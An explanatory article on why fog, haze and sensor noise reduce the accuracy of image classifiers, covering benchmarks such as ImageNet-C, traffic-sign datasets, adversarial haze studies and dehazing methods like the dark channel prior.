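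Noise harms the early layers differently from haze. An edge filter with weights of 1 and −1 subtracts one pixel from another, which cancels their shared brightness but not their independent errors, so it produces small false edges on a blank wall. Many networks then apply max-pooling, which keeps only the largest output in each block of four. The largest of four independent Gaussian errors averages about one standard deviation above zero, so noise raises the pooled outputs even though it averages to zero in the image.

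### Normalisation with the wrong statistics

Many networks, including ResNet-50, contain batch normalisation. During training, this step computes the mean and standard deviation of each channel over a batch of images, then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The network also stores running averages of both statistics. After training, it uses these stored values to normalise every new image, even if the image's own statistics are quite different.

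Take a channel that simply measures brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, with a stored mean of 0.5 and a stored spread of 0.2. Uniform haze with t = 0.3 and A = 0.9 changes the mean to

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78

and the spread to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The network still subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.2. The normalised values therefore centre on (0.78 − 0.5)/0.2 = 1.4 with a spread of 0.06/0.2 = 0.3, while later layers were trained on values centred on 0 with a spread of 1.

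The normalised value of a dark digit with a brightness of 0.1 changes from −2 to 0.8, which would have indicated a fairly bright surface in the training pictures. The value of a light panel with a brightness of 0.9 stays at 2.

In this example, replacing the stored statistics with 0.78 and 0.06 would restore the original values exactly. Re-estimating normalisation statistics in use is based on this idea. The correction works because the haze multiplied every pixel by the same factor and added the same constant. But in a street scene, t falls with distance, so different parts of the picture need different corrections.

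For example, two identical signs might stand 10 m and 50 m away in fog with a visibility of 100 m, which gives t = 0.74 for the near sign and t = 0.22 for the far one. Without fog, their dark parts are at 0.2 and their light parts at 0.8. With A = 0.9 again, the near sign ranges from 0.38 to 0.83 in the foggy picture, and the far sign from 0.75 to 0.88. A correction that restores the near sign leaves the far one between 0.69 and 0.87, with less than a third of its proper contrast. A correction that restores the far sign stretches the near one to between −1.45 and 0.56. Batch normalisation uses one mean and one spread per channel for the whole picture, so no choice of these values restores both signs.

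Rescaling can't recover an edge that an earlier layer has set to zero, so the correction has to happen before the edge is lost.

### The frequency account

Haze and noise change different spatial frequencies, which helps explain why a network that tolerates one may fail on the other. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) examines why training on images with added Gaussian noise made networks more accurate on noisy and many blurred images but less accurate on foggy and low-contrast ones.

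To find which frequencies each corruption changes, researchers subtracted the clean picture from the corrupted one and measured the difference at each frequency. For fog and reduced contrast, most of the difference was at low frequencies. Gaussian noise was spread evenly across all frequencies, as white noise always is.

The next test added a single wave pattern of fixed strength to each test picture, at many different frequencies in turn. An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. A network trained with Gaussian noise made far fewer errors at high frequencies but more at the lowest ones. Tests with bands of random noise gave the same result. When the noise was confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half the noise-trained network's.

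Yin and colleagues also trained networks behind filters. A low-pass filter removes fine detail and a high-pass filter removes broad variations in brightness. These are the accuracies, in percent, of five versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Version | Clean | Gaussian noise | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 | 44.9 | 57.2 | 44.5 |
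| Gaussian-noise training | 74.3 | 69.6 | 47.4 | 35.8 |
| Low-pass filter | 70.8 | 49.0 | 40.3 | 34.7 |
| High-pass filter | 75.0 | 39.8 | 64.6 | 49.1 |
| AutoAugment | 77.3 | 58.0 | 65.3 | 56.6 |

The noise-trained network and the network with a low-pass filter in front of it both did better on noise and worse on fog. The high-pass filter did the reverse. Yin and colleagues conclude that noise makes fine detail unreliable during training, so the network learns to depend on broad areas of light and dark, which fog alters. AutoAugment, which trains on a varied mixture of image transformations, improved all four scores, so a network can get better on noise without getting worse on fog.

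Uniform haze weakens broad and fine detail in the same proportion. Fog is still called a low-frequency corruption because most of the variation in a photograph is at low frequencies, so most of the change is there too.

An experiment by Yin and colleagues shows the limits of the frequency account. They trained a network on small pictures in ten classes, adding random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves, as expected, but its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the densest. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but can't easily ignore low ones, because the low ones carry most of the information in a photograph. It may also matter that fog reduces the contrast of the object, while this noise only adds a pattern.

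### Later tests of the frequency account

Other methods that favour low frequencies or suppress noise have also failed to help with fog. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) describes a training method that steers a network towards low-frequency features. The network's accuracy fell from 70.8% to 68.8% on fog and from 53.8% to 52.6% on low contrast, although the method worked well against blur. *PushPull-Net* (2024) adds inhibition to a network's filters so that opposing responses partly cancel. This cut the error on high-frequency corruptions by about 7% but gave no improvement on the group containing fog, frost, brightness and contrast. In one of the two versions tested, the reported uncertainty is nearly as large as the 7% reduction.

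The order of training can also matter. In *FastDINOv2* (2025), networks trained on low-frequency images first and fine detail later were more robust than the baseline to fog and other low-frequency corruptions. The proposed reason is that seeing fine detail late made the networks rely on it more. *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* (2024) reports that adding wave patterns to training images also helps against most corruptions, most clearly against noise.

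Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found that networks are especially vulnerable to fog when trained for tasks where surface pattern matters more than outline. One such task, useful for self-driving cars, is recognising whether the ground ahead is grass, leaves or another surface. The networks based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies, which contain shading and camera effects. The mildest synthetic fog cut accuracy by as much as 70%, while mild blur made little difference.

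When Şirin and colleagues deleted the lowest frequencies from both training and test images, accuracy improved by up to 10% on normal images and up to 40% on foggy ones. This may be because, in the scattering model, airlight adds most to average brightness and broad gradients. Deleting these removes much of the airlight but does not restore the lost contrast. Networks trained on ordinary small photographs of objects used a wider range of frequencies and did not have the same weakness.

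Frequency preference alone is a poor predictor of a network's robustness to corruptions in general. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training. Accuracy on low-frequency images had no meaningful correlation with average robustness to corruptions. Models with some ability to use high frequencies tended to be more robust, but the benefit levelled off or reversed beyond a certain point. This weakens any general rule that networks should rely on low frequencies. It does not test the trade-off found by Yin and colleagues, because an average over many corruptions can hide a gain on noise that cancels a loss on fog.

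Networks also differ in which frequencies they are sensitive to. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that this sensitivity depends on the dataset, the training method and the network's design. A result for photographs of animals and furniture may therefore not apply to traffic signs.

### Texture and local shape

Another explanation for these failures is that networks recognise objects by texture, such as fur or brickwork, whereas people use outlines. Texture consists of fine, often faint detail, so haze and noise would obscure it early. The idea comes mainly from an experiment that Robert Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019, using pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. When people chose one of the two objects, they chose the one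 that matched the outline 96% of the time. Gavrikov and Keuper found that an ordinary ResNet-50 did so 21% of the time.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the design of this experiment exaggerated the difference. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so the network had more texture than outline to work with. The texture also contained pieces of contour and colour. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have directed their attention to outlines.

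Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To weaken texture, they smoothed surfaces while preserving strong edges. To disrupt local shape, they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the patches. They used a three-by-three grid to disrupt the overall outline while leaving larger parts intact. The ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with weakened texture, 83% with the outline disrupted and only 28% with local shape disrupted. People kept 76% of their accuracy in the local-shape test.

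These results suggest that the network depended mainly on small parts and the edges that form them. But the smoothing removed only about half of the texture by the researchers' own measure, so the 80% probably understates the importance of texture. Convolutional networks need not depend this heavily on local shape. A ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62% of its accuracy after the local-shape test, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer design, kept 65%.

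None of these tests used haze, but the result matters for reading signs. A 3 and an 8 differ in a few short strokes, so a classifier has to use local shape to tell them apart. Haze lowers the contrast of those strokes, and noise adds false edges around them. Training a network to use overall outlines could help it recognise a truck in fog, but all speed-limit signs in a country may have the same outline.

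### High confidence in a wrong answer

A classifier can misread a hazy picture and still give its answer a high probability. The last layer computes a score z for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The network's class probabilities always add up to 1 and depend only on the differences between scores. Unless the designers add a class for unreadable images, the network has to divide all the probability among the classes it was trained on.

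Suppose a classifier gives a clear picture of a 30 sign scores of 4 for "30", 1 for "80" and 0 for a blank disc. Softmax turns these scores into a 94% probability for "30". If haze only shrank the scores to 1.2, 0.3 and 0, the answer would still be "30", but its probability would fall to 59%. This drop would be useful because it would reflect the weaker evidence in the image.

Haze can also shift the scores, as the batch-normalisation example suggests. In an invented example, a shift that adds 4 to the score for a blank disc makes the network predict "blank disc" with a probability of 92%. This illustrates how confidence can stay high after the evidence for the right answer has almost disappeared. The same shift would favour "blank disc" in other hazy pictures, whatever sign they show.

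Training adjusts the network's probabilities only on the training images, so if none of them are hazy, nothing requires the network to be uncertain about haze. Researchers therefore measure calibration separately from accuracy. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% probability are correct. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) evaluates traffic-sign classifiers on both measures under snow and rain, since a training method could improve one without improving the other. Poor calibration in bad weather would make confidence less useful as a warning signal.

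### Haze designed to cause errors

Someone can also design haze to mislead a network. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *AdvHaze*, added synthetic haze to photographs and searched for versions that changed the answers of four ImageNet classifiers. When the search could adjust only the haze's overall thickness and brightness, it succeeded for 3 to 9% of the pictures. When both could vary smoothly across the picture, it succeeded for at least 96% with every classifier. In one example, the haze changed a classifier's answer from "lakeside" to "alp".

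When Gao and colleagues gave the same ImageNet pictures to the other classifiers, the shaped haze misled them about 20 to 46% of the time. Different networks therefore share some of the weakness, but haze tuned to one network loses much of its effect on another.

Steering models, which are not classifiers, show similar results. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, trained an image generator to add fog to sunny road scenes in a way that also changed a steering model's output. The predicted steering angle moved by about 1.8 radians (just over 100 degrees) on average, but by only about 0.2 radians after the steering models had trained on fog from the same generator. The road was probably still visible in most of these pictures, since training could not have helped this much if the fog had hidden it. But fewer than half of the ten people who judged the pictures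 found the fog realistic, and the generated fog did not have to fit the scattering model.

These experiments show that a network's mistakes depend on the pattern of the haze as well as the amount. Even a smooth pattern can cause a mistake. Tests that use only uniform synthetic fog may therefore miss some failures in real fog, which is often patchy.

The success rates of designed haze do not measure how often natural fog causes errors, because natural fog forms independently of a network's weak points. Designed haze succeeded 96% of the time, but patchy natural fog of the same thickness could cause far fewer errors. The low success rate of uniform haze does not mean that uniform fog is harmless, because Gao and colleagues limited how far the haze's thickness could vary. VGGNet-16 lost 48 percentage points of accuracy in the much heavier haze that Pei and colleagues used, which was not designed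 to cause errors.

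## How much accuracy haze and noise cost

Accuracy losses from different studies are hard to compare because each research group degrades its images differently. A benchmark avoids this problem by testing every network on the same degraded images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark made from ImageNet's validation images.

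### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption. Three are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four are blur, and the rest imitate weather or digital processing, such as fog, snow, low contrast and JPEG compression. Each type has five severities, giving 75 degraded versions of each photograph. The images are only for testing, and Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the same corruptions because they want to measure how well a network handles corruptions it has never seen.

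ImageNet-C simulates fog by blending each photograph with its own random, cloud-like pattern, generated by the diamond-square algorithm. Unlike the scattering model, this method ignores distance, so the fog can be thick over a nearby dog and thin over the hills behind it. A score on these images therefore measures how well a classifier tolerates patchy fog, which may differ from how well it tolerates objects that fade with distance.

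The benchmark's score for one corruption c is the corruption error:

CE_c = Σ E_s,c (network) / Σ E_s,c (AlexNet)

E_s,c is the share of pictures a network misclassifies under corruption c at severity s, and both sums run over the five severities. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower scores are better.

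Suppose that a network's error rates in fog are 30, 35, 40, 50 and 65% at the five severities, and AlexNet's are 65, 70, 80, 90 and 95%. The sums are 220 and 400, so the CE for fog is 220/400, or 55%. If the sums for Gaussian noise are 300 and 400, the CE for noise is 75%, and the mean over these two corruptions is 65%.

A low CE may only reflect good accuracy on clean pictures. The relative CE corrects for this by subtracting the clean error rate from every term. If the clean error is 25% for the network in the example and 45% for AlexNet, the relative CE for fog is

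(220 − 5 × 25) / (400 − 5 × 45) = 95/175 = 54%

For noise, the ratio is 175/175, or 100%. Noise lowers this network's accuracy by exactly as many percentage points as it lowers AlexNet's. The network's CE of 75% looks better only because the network is more accurate on clean pictures.

Results published in 2019 showed a similar pattern in real networks. ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images, but 66% as many in fog and 80% as many under Gaussian noise. Its mean corruption error (mCE) was 76.7%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that relative robustness had hardly changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50, although ResNet-50 was far more accurate.

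### Models of 2025 and 2026

Many current models are trained on huge sets of captioned web images, some of them foggy or grainy. CLIP, for example, learns to match images with captions, and vision-language models answer questions about images in words. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain such effects. Its tests focus on four kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, and snow, which affect these models more. Fog is not on that list, which suggests that it is one of the milder corruptions for them.

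*SwordBench* (2026) reports similar results for CLIP. Of 19 corruptions, only Gaussian and shot noise consistently lowered accuracy across different versions of the network. The harm was visible from severity 3 for Gaussian noise and severity 4 for shot noise. The researchers left severity 5 out of their further experiments because it changes the pictures too drastically, so the results are of little use for judging extreme conditions.

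*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) gives figures for two vision-language models under salt-and-pepper noise, a form of impulse noise that turns a share of the pixels black or white. The pictures show birds and aircraft that differ in small details. In one test, a simple linear classifier used the model's internal features to name the class. In the other, the model answered multiple-choice questions. The table gives accuracy in percent for different shares of damaged pixels:

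| Model, pictures and test | Clean | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, birds, linear | 85.6 | 80.2 | 75.5 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, birds, multiple choice | 74.0 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 65.6 |
| InternVL3, birds, linear | 69.4 | 67.3 | 61.7 | 56.3 |
| InternVL3, birds, multiple choice | 61.2 | 61.0 | 60.8 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, aircraft, linear | 62.1 | 60.9 | 59.3 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, aircraft, multiple choice | 94.8 | 90.2 | 87.5 | 84.1 |

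Noise still lowers these models' accuracy despite large-scale pretraining. The size of the loss also depends on the test, so a single robustness figure for a model such as Qwen2.5-VL would hide this variation. The heaviest noise lowered InternVL3's accuracy on birds by 13 points with the linear classifier but by less than 2 with multiple choice, perhaps because a coarse impression of a bird is often enough to choose between a few options. For Qwen2.5-VL on aircraft, accuracy fell more with multiple choice than with the linear classifier.

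Accuracy on clean pictures doesn't predict robustness well either. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions in which the two were only weakly correlated. It also cites a finding that as a corruption gets stronger, CLIP's features for all pictures move closer together, both within a class and between classes, which makes the classes harder to tell apart.

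Researchers still publish mCE values for newer models, but they have changed the baseline. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) divides by the errors of a large CLIP model instead of AlexNet's, so a score of 100% means as many errors as that CLIP model makes and can't be compared with the scores from 2019. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies its noise and weather corruptions at three severities instead of five, so its results aren't directly comparable either.

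Recent classification figures for fog are scarcer. Oshasha, Djungu and colleagues (2025), in *EDCST*, built a transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of a picture to one another, and trained it on synthetic fog that gradually thickened. On a dataset of 15,500 pictures, its accuracy was 84.4% without fog and 74.2% at the highest fog setting. Because the network had trained on fog, this loss of about 10 points is closer to the loss that remains after such training than to the full loss for a network trained on clear pictures.

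Patchy fog reduced the network's accuracy by 19.1%, while uniform fog reduced it by only 6.8%. Uneven haze is probably harder for a network. Training exposure may explain part of the difference, since uniform fog appeared throughout training and patchy fog only in the second half. But another type, whose density followed the content of the picture, appeared only in the last quarter and reduced accuracy by just 8.9%. These results come from one study of one new network design, and its fog settings cannot be converted into visibility.

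### Traffic signs under haze, noise and camera faults

Traffic signs have bolder colours and simpler shapes than birds, so they might stay recognisable under more degradation. In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) collected more than two million pictures of 14 types of sign, some from Belgian street videos and some from a game engine. They added 12 kinds of degradation at five levels. They trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 undegraded real pictures and tested them on 3,334 real pictures for each kind and level of degradation, or 200,040 in all.

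Haze had relatively little effect on a small convolutional network and on classifiers that used the pixels' colour or grey values directly. Classifiers that used a summary of edge directions lost accuracy steadily as the haze thickened. The convolutional network lost accuracy steadily as noise increased. Video-compression errors, which shift parts of the picture, did the most damage. Even at the mildest level they reduced every method's accuracy by at least 30%, while severe blur and overexposure reduced it by at least 27%.

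Haze may have had only a mild effect partly because Temel and colleagues normalised the brightness values before classification. They credit this step with making darkening almost harmless, and it could also undo part of the haze on a flat sign. The thickness of the haze is unknown. An operator made it in video-editing software from a translucent veil, a blur and changes in exposure, brightness and contrast, then positioned it by hand in each frame to suggest depth.

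Atif and colleagues tested 13 camera failures in 103 settings, though not haze, and found that accuracy can drop suddenly as noise increases. InceptionV3, the network that fell to random guessing on the German signs, did so at a noise level of only 0.6 on a scale that ran up to 5. Networks that had also trained on simulated failures stayed above 90% at every level below 1, so most of the drop was mismatch loss. Ordinary networks also lost accuracy sharply when brightness was multiplied by less than 0.3 or more than 1.5, but changes within that range had little effect.

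The German signs come from a benchmark with 39,209 training and 12,630 test pictures in 43 classes. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021) also uses it to test classifiers under Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise. Because the photographs vary in brightness, the benchmark can be used to test the effect of brightness without simulation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) separates the dark from the bright pictures in the ten largest classes and reports that ordinary classifiers reach only about 50% accuracy under this shift. Dark pictures probably also contain more noise, so this figure probably reflects both brightness and noise.

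A newer benchmark, from *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026), covers far more kinds of sign. It combines existing collections with pictures from the web and has 454 classes, with 233,611 pictures for testing. The paper compares conventional networks, networks that first learn from unlabelled pictures, and vision-language models. CLIP performed strongly on rare signs and on datasets and regions left out of training. The benchmark also tests unclear pictures, but these include blur, obstruction, distance and motion as well as weather, so a low score would not show that fog was the cause.

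### Photographs of real fog

Datasets of real fog are small, and most are for detection or segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel). One of the most useful is ACDC, which *A-BDD* (Assion, Gressner and colleagues, 2024) describes as roughly 4,000 street pictures divided equally among fog, night, rain and snow. Each picture is paired with one of the same place in fair weather, but the fair-weather pictures lacked labels, so researchers could not measure the drop in accuracy directly by scoring a network on both.

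Assion and colleagues measured a drop in segmentation accuracy on ACDC, but in rain, not fog. They trained a network on BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and measured its mean intersection over union (mIoU), the average overlap between predicted and true regions. It scored 61.43 on BDD100K and 50.67 on ACDC's rain pictures. Weather accounts for only part of this 11-point drop, because the datasets also differ in other ways, such as location and camera.

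A small loss of accuracy in real fog can be just as hard to interpret. Assion and colleagues found only 43 usable fog pictures in BDD100K for their comparison, and noted that its bad-weather pictures are often hard to tell from fair-weather ones. A network could do well on such pictures and still fail in dense fog. This may also explain why the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested lost so little accuracy in real fog, while those of Chaar and Weidl failed in dense synthetic fog.

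### Whether synthetic haze can replace real haze

Because so little real fog is available, it matters how closely synthetic fog resembles it. In *Data Efficient Single Image Dehazing via Adversarial Auto-Augmentation*, Shyam and Yoo extracted features from pictures of real haze and pictures made from the scattering model. They plotted these features with t-SNE, which places pictures with similar features close together on a flat map. The two kinds of haze barely overlapped.

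They suggest three causes for the separation on the t-SNE map. Synthetic datasets usually assume grey airlight, and they use the same scattering coefficient across the whole image. Cameras also apply different tone curves, which change the colours of a whole collection. Tone curves have little to do with haze, so some of the separation may only reflect differences between cameras. The map also distorts distances, and a gap on it does not measure how much accuracy a classifier would lose.

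Assion and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They added synthetic fog at five densities to 1,820 clear BDD100K pictures, using estimated distances, an overcast sky and blur that increases with distance. They then trained a weather classifier on 4,310 internet photographs of fog, rain, snow and sun, and it classified 78.5% of the ACDC pictures correctly. They tested it on 800 of their synthetic pictures at each density, and it recognised fog in 289 at the lowest density and 797 at the highest. When the fog came from Albumentations, a common image-processing library, it recognised fog in at most 348 of 800 pictures.

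This is good evidence that a network detects the new fog more easily than the library's fog, but weaker evidence that the new fog resembles real fog. The weather network classified only 68% of the real fog pictures in ACDC correctly, so a success rate of over 99% on the new fog suggests that it exaggerates the signs of fog. The network also classified as fog 567 of 800 pictures that had heavy synthetic rain streaks and a grey sky but no added fog. It had only four possible labels, so a picture could be labelled fog just because the other three fit worse.

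Distances between the sets of pictures support this doubt. Assion and colleagues used CMMD, which compares two sets by their CLIP features and is near zero when both contain the same kind of picture. On BDD100K, the distance to real fog was 0.66 for clear pictures and between 0.90 and 1.41 for synthetic fog. By this measure, adding synthetic fog made the pictures less like real fog, but the result is shaky because the reference set was 43 pictures of mild fog.

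ACDC provides a firmer reference, with 1,800 fog pictures. Pictures from another dataset with the lightest synthetic fog were at a distance of 4.28 from these, and those with the densest two levels were at about 3.9, so thicker fog did bring the pictures closer. But ACDC's own clear pictures were closer still, at 2.26. The camera and the streets evidently affect CLIP's features as much as the weather does.

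Synthetic fog is useful for comparing classifiers under identical conditions and for finding failures. But the drop in accuracy it causes is a poor estimate of the drop on a real foggy road, and could be too high or too low.

### When corruptions overlap

Averaging over many corruptions can also hide worse performance in fog, even if every picture is realistic. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruptions as average accuracy weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the world. Nobody knows those frequencies, so the mCE gives its 15 types equal weight. Three of them are noise and one is fog. If a training method lowers the CE by 30 points for each type of noise, raises it by 30 points for fog, and leaves the other types unchanged, the mCE still improves by (90 − 30)/15 = 4 points. Yin and colleagues found that networks trained on noise do tend to get worse in fog.

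Counting three types of noise separately would be reasonable if they tested different abilities. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici measured whether they do in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021). They define a robustness score R as accuracy on corrupted pictures divided by accuracy on clean ones. For two corruptions, they train three copies of a network, one on clean pictures only and one with each corruption added. The overlapping score is the share of the possible gain in R on one corruption that comes from training on the other, averaged over both directions, with negative results set to zero.

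Suppose the ordinary copy keeps 50% of its accuracy under shot noise, a copy trained on shot noise keeps 90%, and a copy trained on Gaussian noise keeps 82%. The Gaussian-trained copy gains 32 of the possible 40 points, or 0.8. If the reverse direction also gives 0.8, the overlapping score is 0.8. A score of 1 means the two corruptions are interchangeable for this purpose, and 0 means training on one does not help with the other.

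Laugros and colleagues trained thirty networks on 100 ImageNet classes and found strong overlap among the three types of noise. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, overlapped significantly as well. The researchers then split ImageNet-C into the eight types with the most overlap (noise, blur and pixelation) and the remaining seven, which include fog, and compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with versions trained for robustness. They also hid a square of each picture behind a plain patch, a corruption that overlaps with none of the 15. The table gives CE values in percent, with lower values better:

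| Training | Noise, blur, pixelation | Other seven, including fog | Hidden square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 63 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 72 |

All three methods improved most on the group with more overlap. AugMix did better than ANT on the group that contains fog, although ANT has the better (lower) mCE over all 15 corruptions, at about 64 compared with about 66 for AugMix. ANT did worse than ordinary training when a patch hid part of the picture, as mud on a lens might.

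Overlap can also come from how researchers build a corruption. Temel and colleagues added computer-generated signs with every degradation except haze to their training pictures, and accuracy on haze still rose for six of the seven classifiers, by 1.4 to 3.5%. Their haze effect reuses the smoothing and exposure filters from their blur and overexposure effects, so the classifiers had already trained on pictures made with those filters. The gain might not carry over to real haze.

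The number of settings per corruption can skew an average in the same way. Of the 103 settings that Atif and colleagues tested, 36 put dirt on the lens and 9 added noise. A plain average would give dirt four times the weight of noise, only because of how many dirt pictures were available. They instead report a separate range of accuracies for each failure, which keeps the collapse under noise visible.

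## How dehazing algorithms work

A dehazing program takes one hazy picture, I, and estimates J, the picture that the camera would have recorded in clear air. In the scattering model, I = tJ + (1 − t)A, only I is known. He, Sun and Tang (2011), in *Single Image Haze Removal Using Dark Channel Prior*, note that a colour picture with N pixels gives 3N equations, one for each colour at each pixel, but 4N + 3 unknowns: 3N values of J, N values of t and three values of A.

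The same pixel value could therefore come from many scenes. With A = 220, a value of 180 could come from a dark surface of 40 seen through t = 0.22, a grey surface of 100 seen through t = 0.33, or a pale surface of 180 with no haze. To choose between them, a program has to assume something about what clear scenes look like. One method that He and colleagues discuss assumes that clear pictures have strong local contrast, and it tends to produce oversaturated colours. Another assumes that the shading of a surface varies independently of the haze in front of it, and it needs variation in colour, which dense haze removes.

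Knowing the distances would remove most of the difficulty. In uniform haze, t = exp(−βd), so a single β would replace the N separate values of t and leave 3N + 4 unknowns.

### The dark channel prior

A prior is an assumption that a program makes before it sees a particular picture. He and colleagues assume that almost every small patch of a clear outdoor scene contains something very dark in at least one colour. It may be a shadow, a dark object such as a tree trunk, or a strongly coloured surface, since a pure red has almost no green or blue. They define the dark channel of a picture J at pixel x as the lowest value of any colour c at any pixel y in a patch Ω(x) around x:

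J_dark(x) = min over y in Ω(x) of [min over c of J_c(y)]

"Single Image Haze Removal Using Dark Channel Prior" tested the assumption on 5,000 clear daytime photographs with the sky cut out by hand. In the dark channel, computed with patches of 15 by 15 pixels, about 75% of the values were zero and 90% were below 25 on the 0–255 scale.

Airlight brightens these dark pixels, so the dark channel of a hazy picture shows roughly how thick the haze is at each point. To estimate A, the algorithm takes the 0.1% of pixels with the highest dark-channel values, which are usually the haziest, and picks the one that is brightest in the original picture. It doesn't search the whole picture because, in sunshine, the brightest pixel may belong to a white car or building.

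To estimate t, the algorithm divides the scattering equation by A and takes the minimum over each patch, treating t as constant within it:

dark(I/A) = t · dark(J/A) + 1 − t

The prior sets dark(J/A) to zero, which leaves

t = 1 − dark(I/A)

He and colleagues multiply the last term by 0.95 to keep a little haze on distant objects, because a picture without any looks unnatural. In the example sign at 50 m, haze has raised the dark parts from 40 to 180, so the estimate is 1 − 0.95 × 180/220 = 0.22, which matches the true value. The match is partly luck, because the factor of 0.95 happens to make up for the dark parts having started at 40 rather than zero, which alone would have lowered the estimate to 0.18.

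These estimates are blocky because each comes from a whole patch. Where the outline of a nearby truck crosses a patch, the darkest pixel belongs to the truck, so the distant background beside it is given the truck's high t and keeps its haze, leaving a pale halo around the truck. Smaller patches would narrow the halo, but they are less likely to contain anything dark, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels produced oversaturated colours.

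He and colleagues remove most of the halos by refining the map of t. They look for the values of t that minimise

E(t) = tᵀLt + λ(t − t̃)ᵀ(t − t̃)

Here t̃ is the blocky map written as a list of numbers, and L is a matrix computed from the colours of neighbouring pixels. The first term penalises changes in t that do not follow changes in colour, which moves the edges of the map onto the outlines of objects. The second term keeps t only loosely near the blocky estimate, because λ is 0.0001. Most of the computing time went into this step. A picture of 600 by 400 pixels took 10 to 20 seconds on a desktop computer of the time.

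With A and t in hand, the algorithm solves the scattering model for J:

J = (I − A)/max(t, 0.1) + A

The limit of 0.1 prevents division by values near zero. For the example sign, the formula returns about 40 for the dark parts and 202 for the light parts, very close to the originals.

### White vehicles, pale roads and the sky

The algorithm misestimates t where a patch would contain nothing dark even without haze. If the lowest haze-free value in the patch, divided by A, is m instead of zero, the equation for t gives t(1 − m) rather than the true t. The algorithm therefore overestimates the haze over pale surfaces.

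Suppose the side of a white van has a brightness of 190 and is 10 m away in fog with a visibility of 100 m, so t is 0.74. The fog raises the brightness only to 198. With A = 220, the algorithm estimates t as 1 − 0.95 × 198/220, or about 0.15, and computes a brightness of 68, which makes the white van dark grey. Refinement may reduce the error if there are tyres or windows nearby, but it can do little for a large blank panel.

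He and colleagues show this failure on white marble and say it could also occur on snowy ground and white walls. They argue that it matters little because haze is rarely visible in such scenes. That may be true in photography, but drivers often see white vans and pale concrete roads in fog.

They consider the sky harmless because, although its brightness breaks the prior, it is infinitely far away, so an estimate of t near zero is correct. However, *HazeFlux* (Liu, Xue and Vazquez-Corral, 2026) lists the sky among the regions where methods based on such priors often distort colours or leave halos. One possible explanation is the inversion formula. Where t is at its lower limit, the program multiplies every difference from A by 10, so a patch of sky 5 values darker than A comes out 50 values darker.

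Uneven sunlight also causes errors, because the algorithm uses one value of the atmospheric light, A, for the whole picture. In an example from He and colleagues, the sky was bright on the left and dim on the right. The algorithm took A from the bright side and made the right side too dark.

### Networks that predict the haze

A neural network can learn its assumptions from examples. DehazeNet, which Cai, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2016, predicts t from a small hazy patch. The program then estimates A from the haziest pixels and inverts the model as before. Training examples are easy to make because t is nearly constant within a small patch. Developers can take any clear patch, choose a random t and compute the hazy version without knowing any distances.

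A network trained to predict t accurately does not necessarily produce an accurate picture. At t = 0.05, an error of 0.02 changes the restored contrast far more than it does at t = 0.7, and an error in A adds to the damage. AOD-Net, published by Li, Peng and colleagues in 2017, folds t and A into one quantity K, which the network predicts for every pixel:

J = K·I − K + b

K = [(I − A)/t + (A − b)] / (I − 1)

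Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and b is a constant, usually 1. Substituting the second equation into the first gives back J = (I − A)/t + A, so the physical model is unchanged. The network outputs K directly and never computes the second equation. Training compares the dehazed image with the true clear image, so the network learns to avoid the errors that damage the image most.

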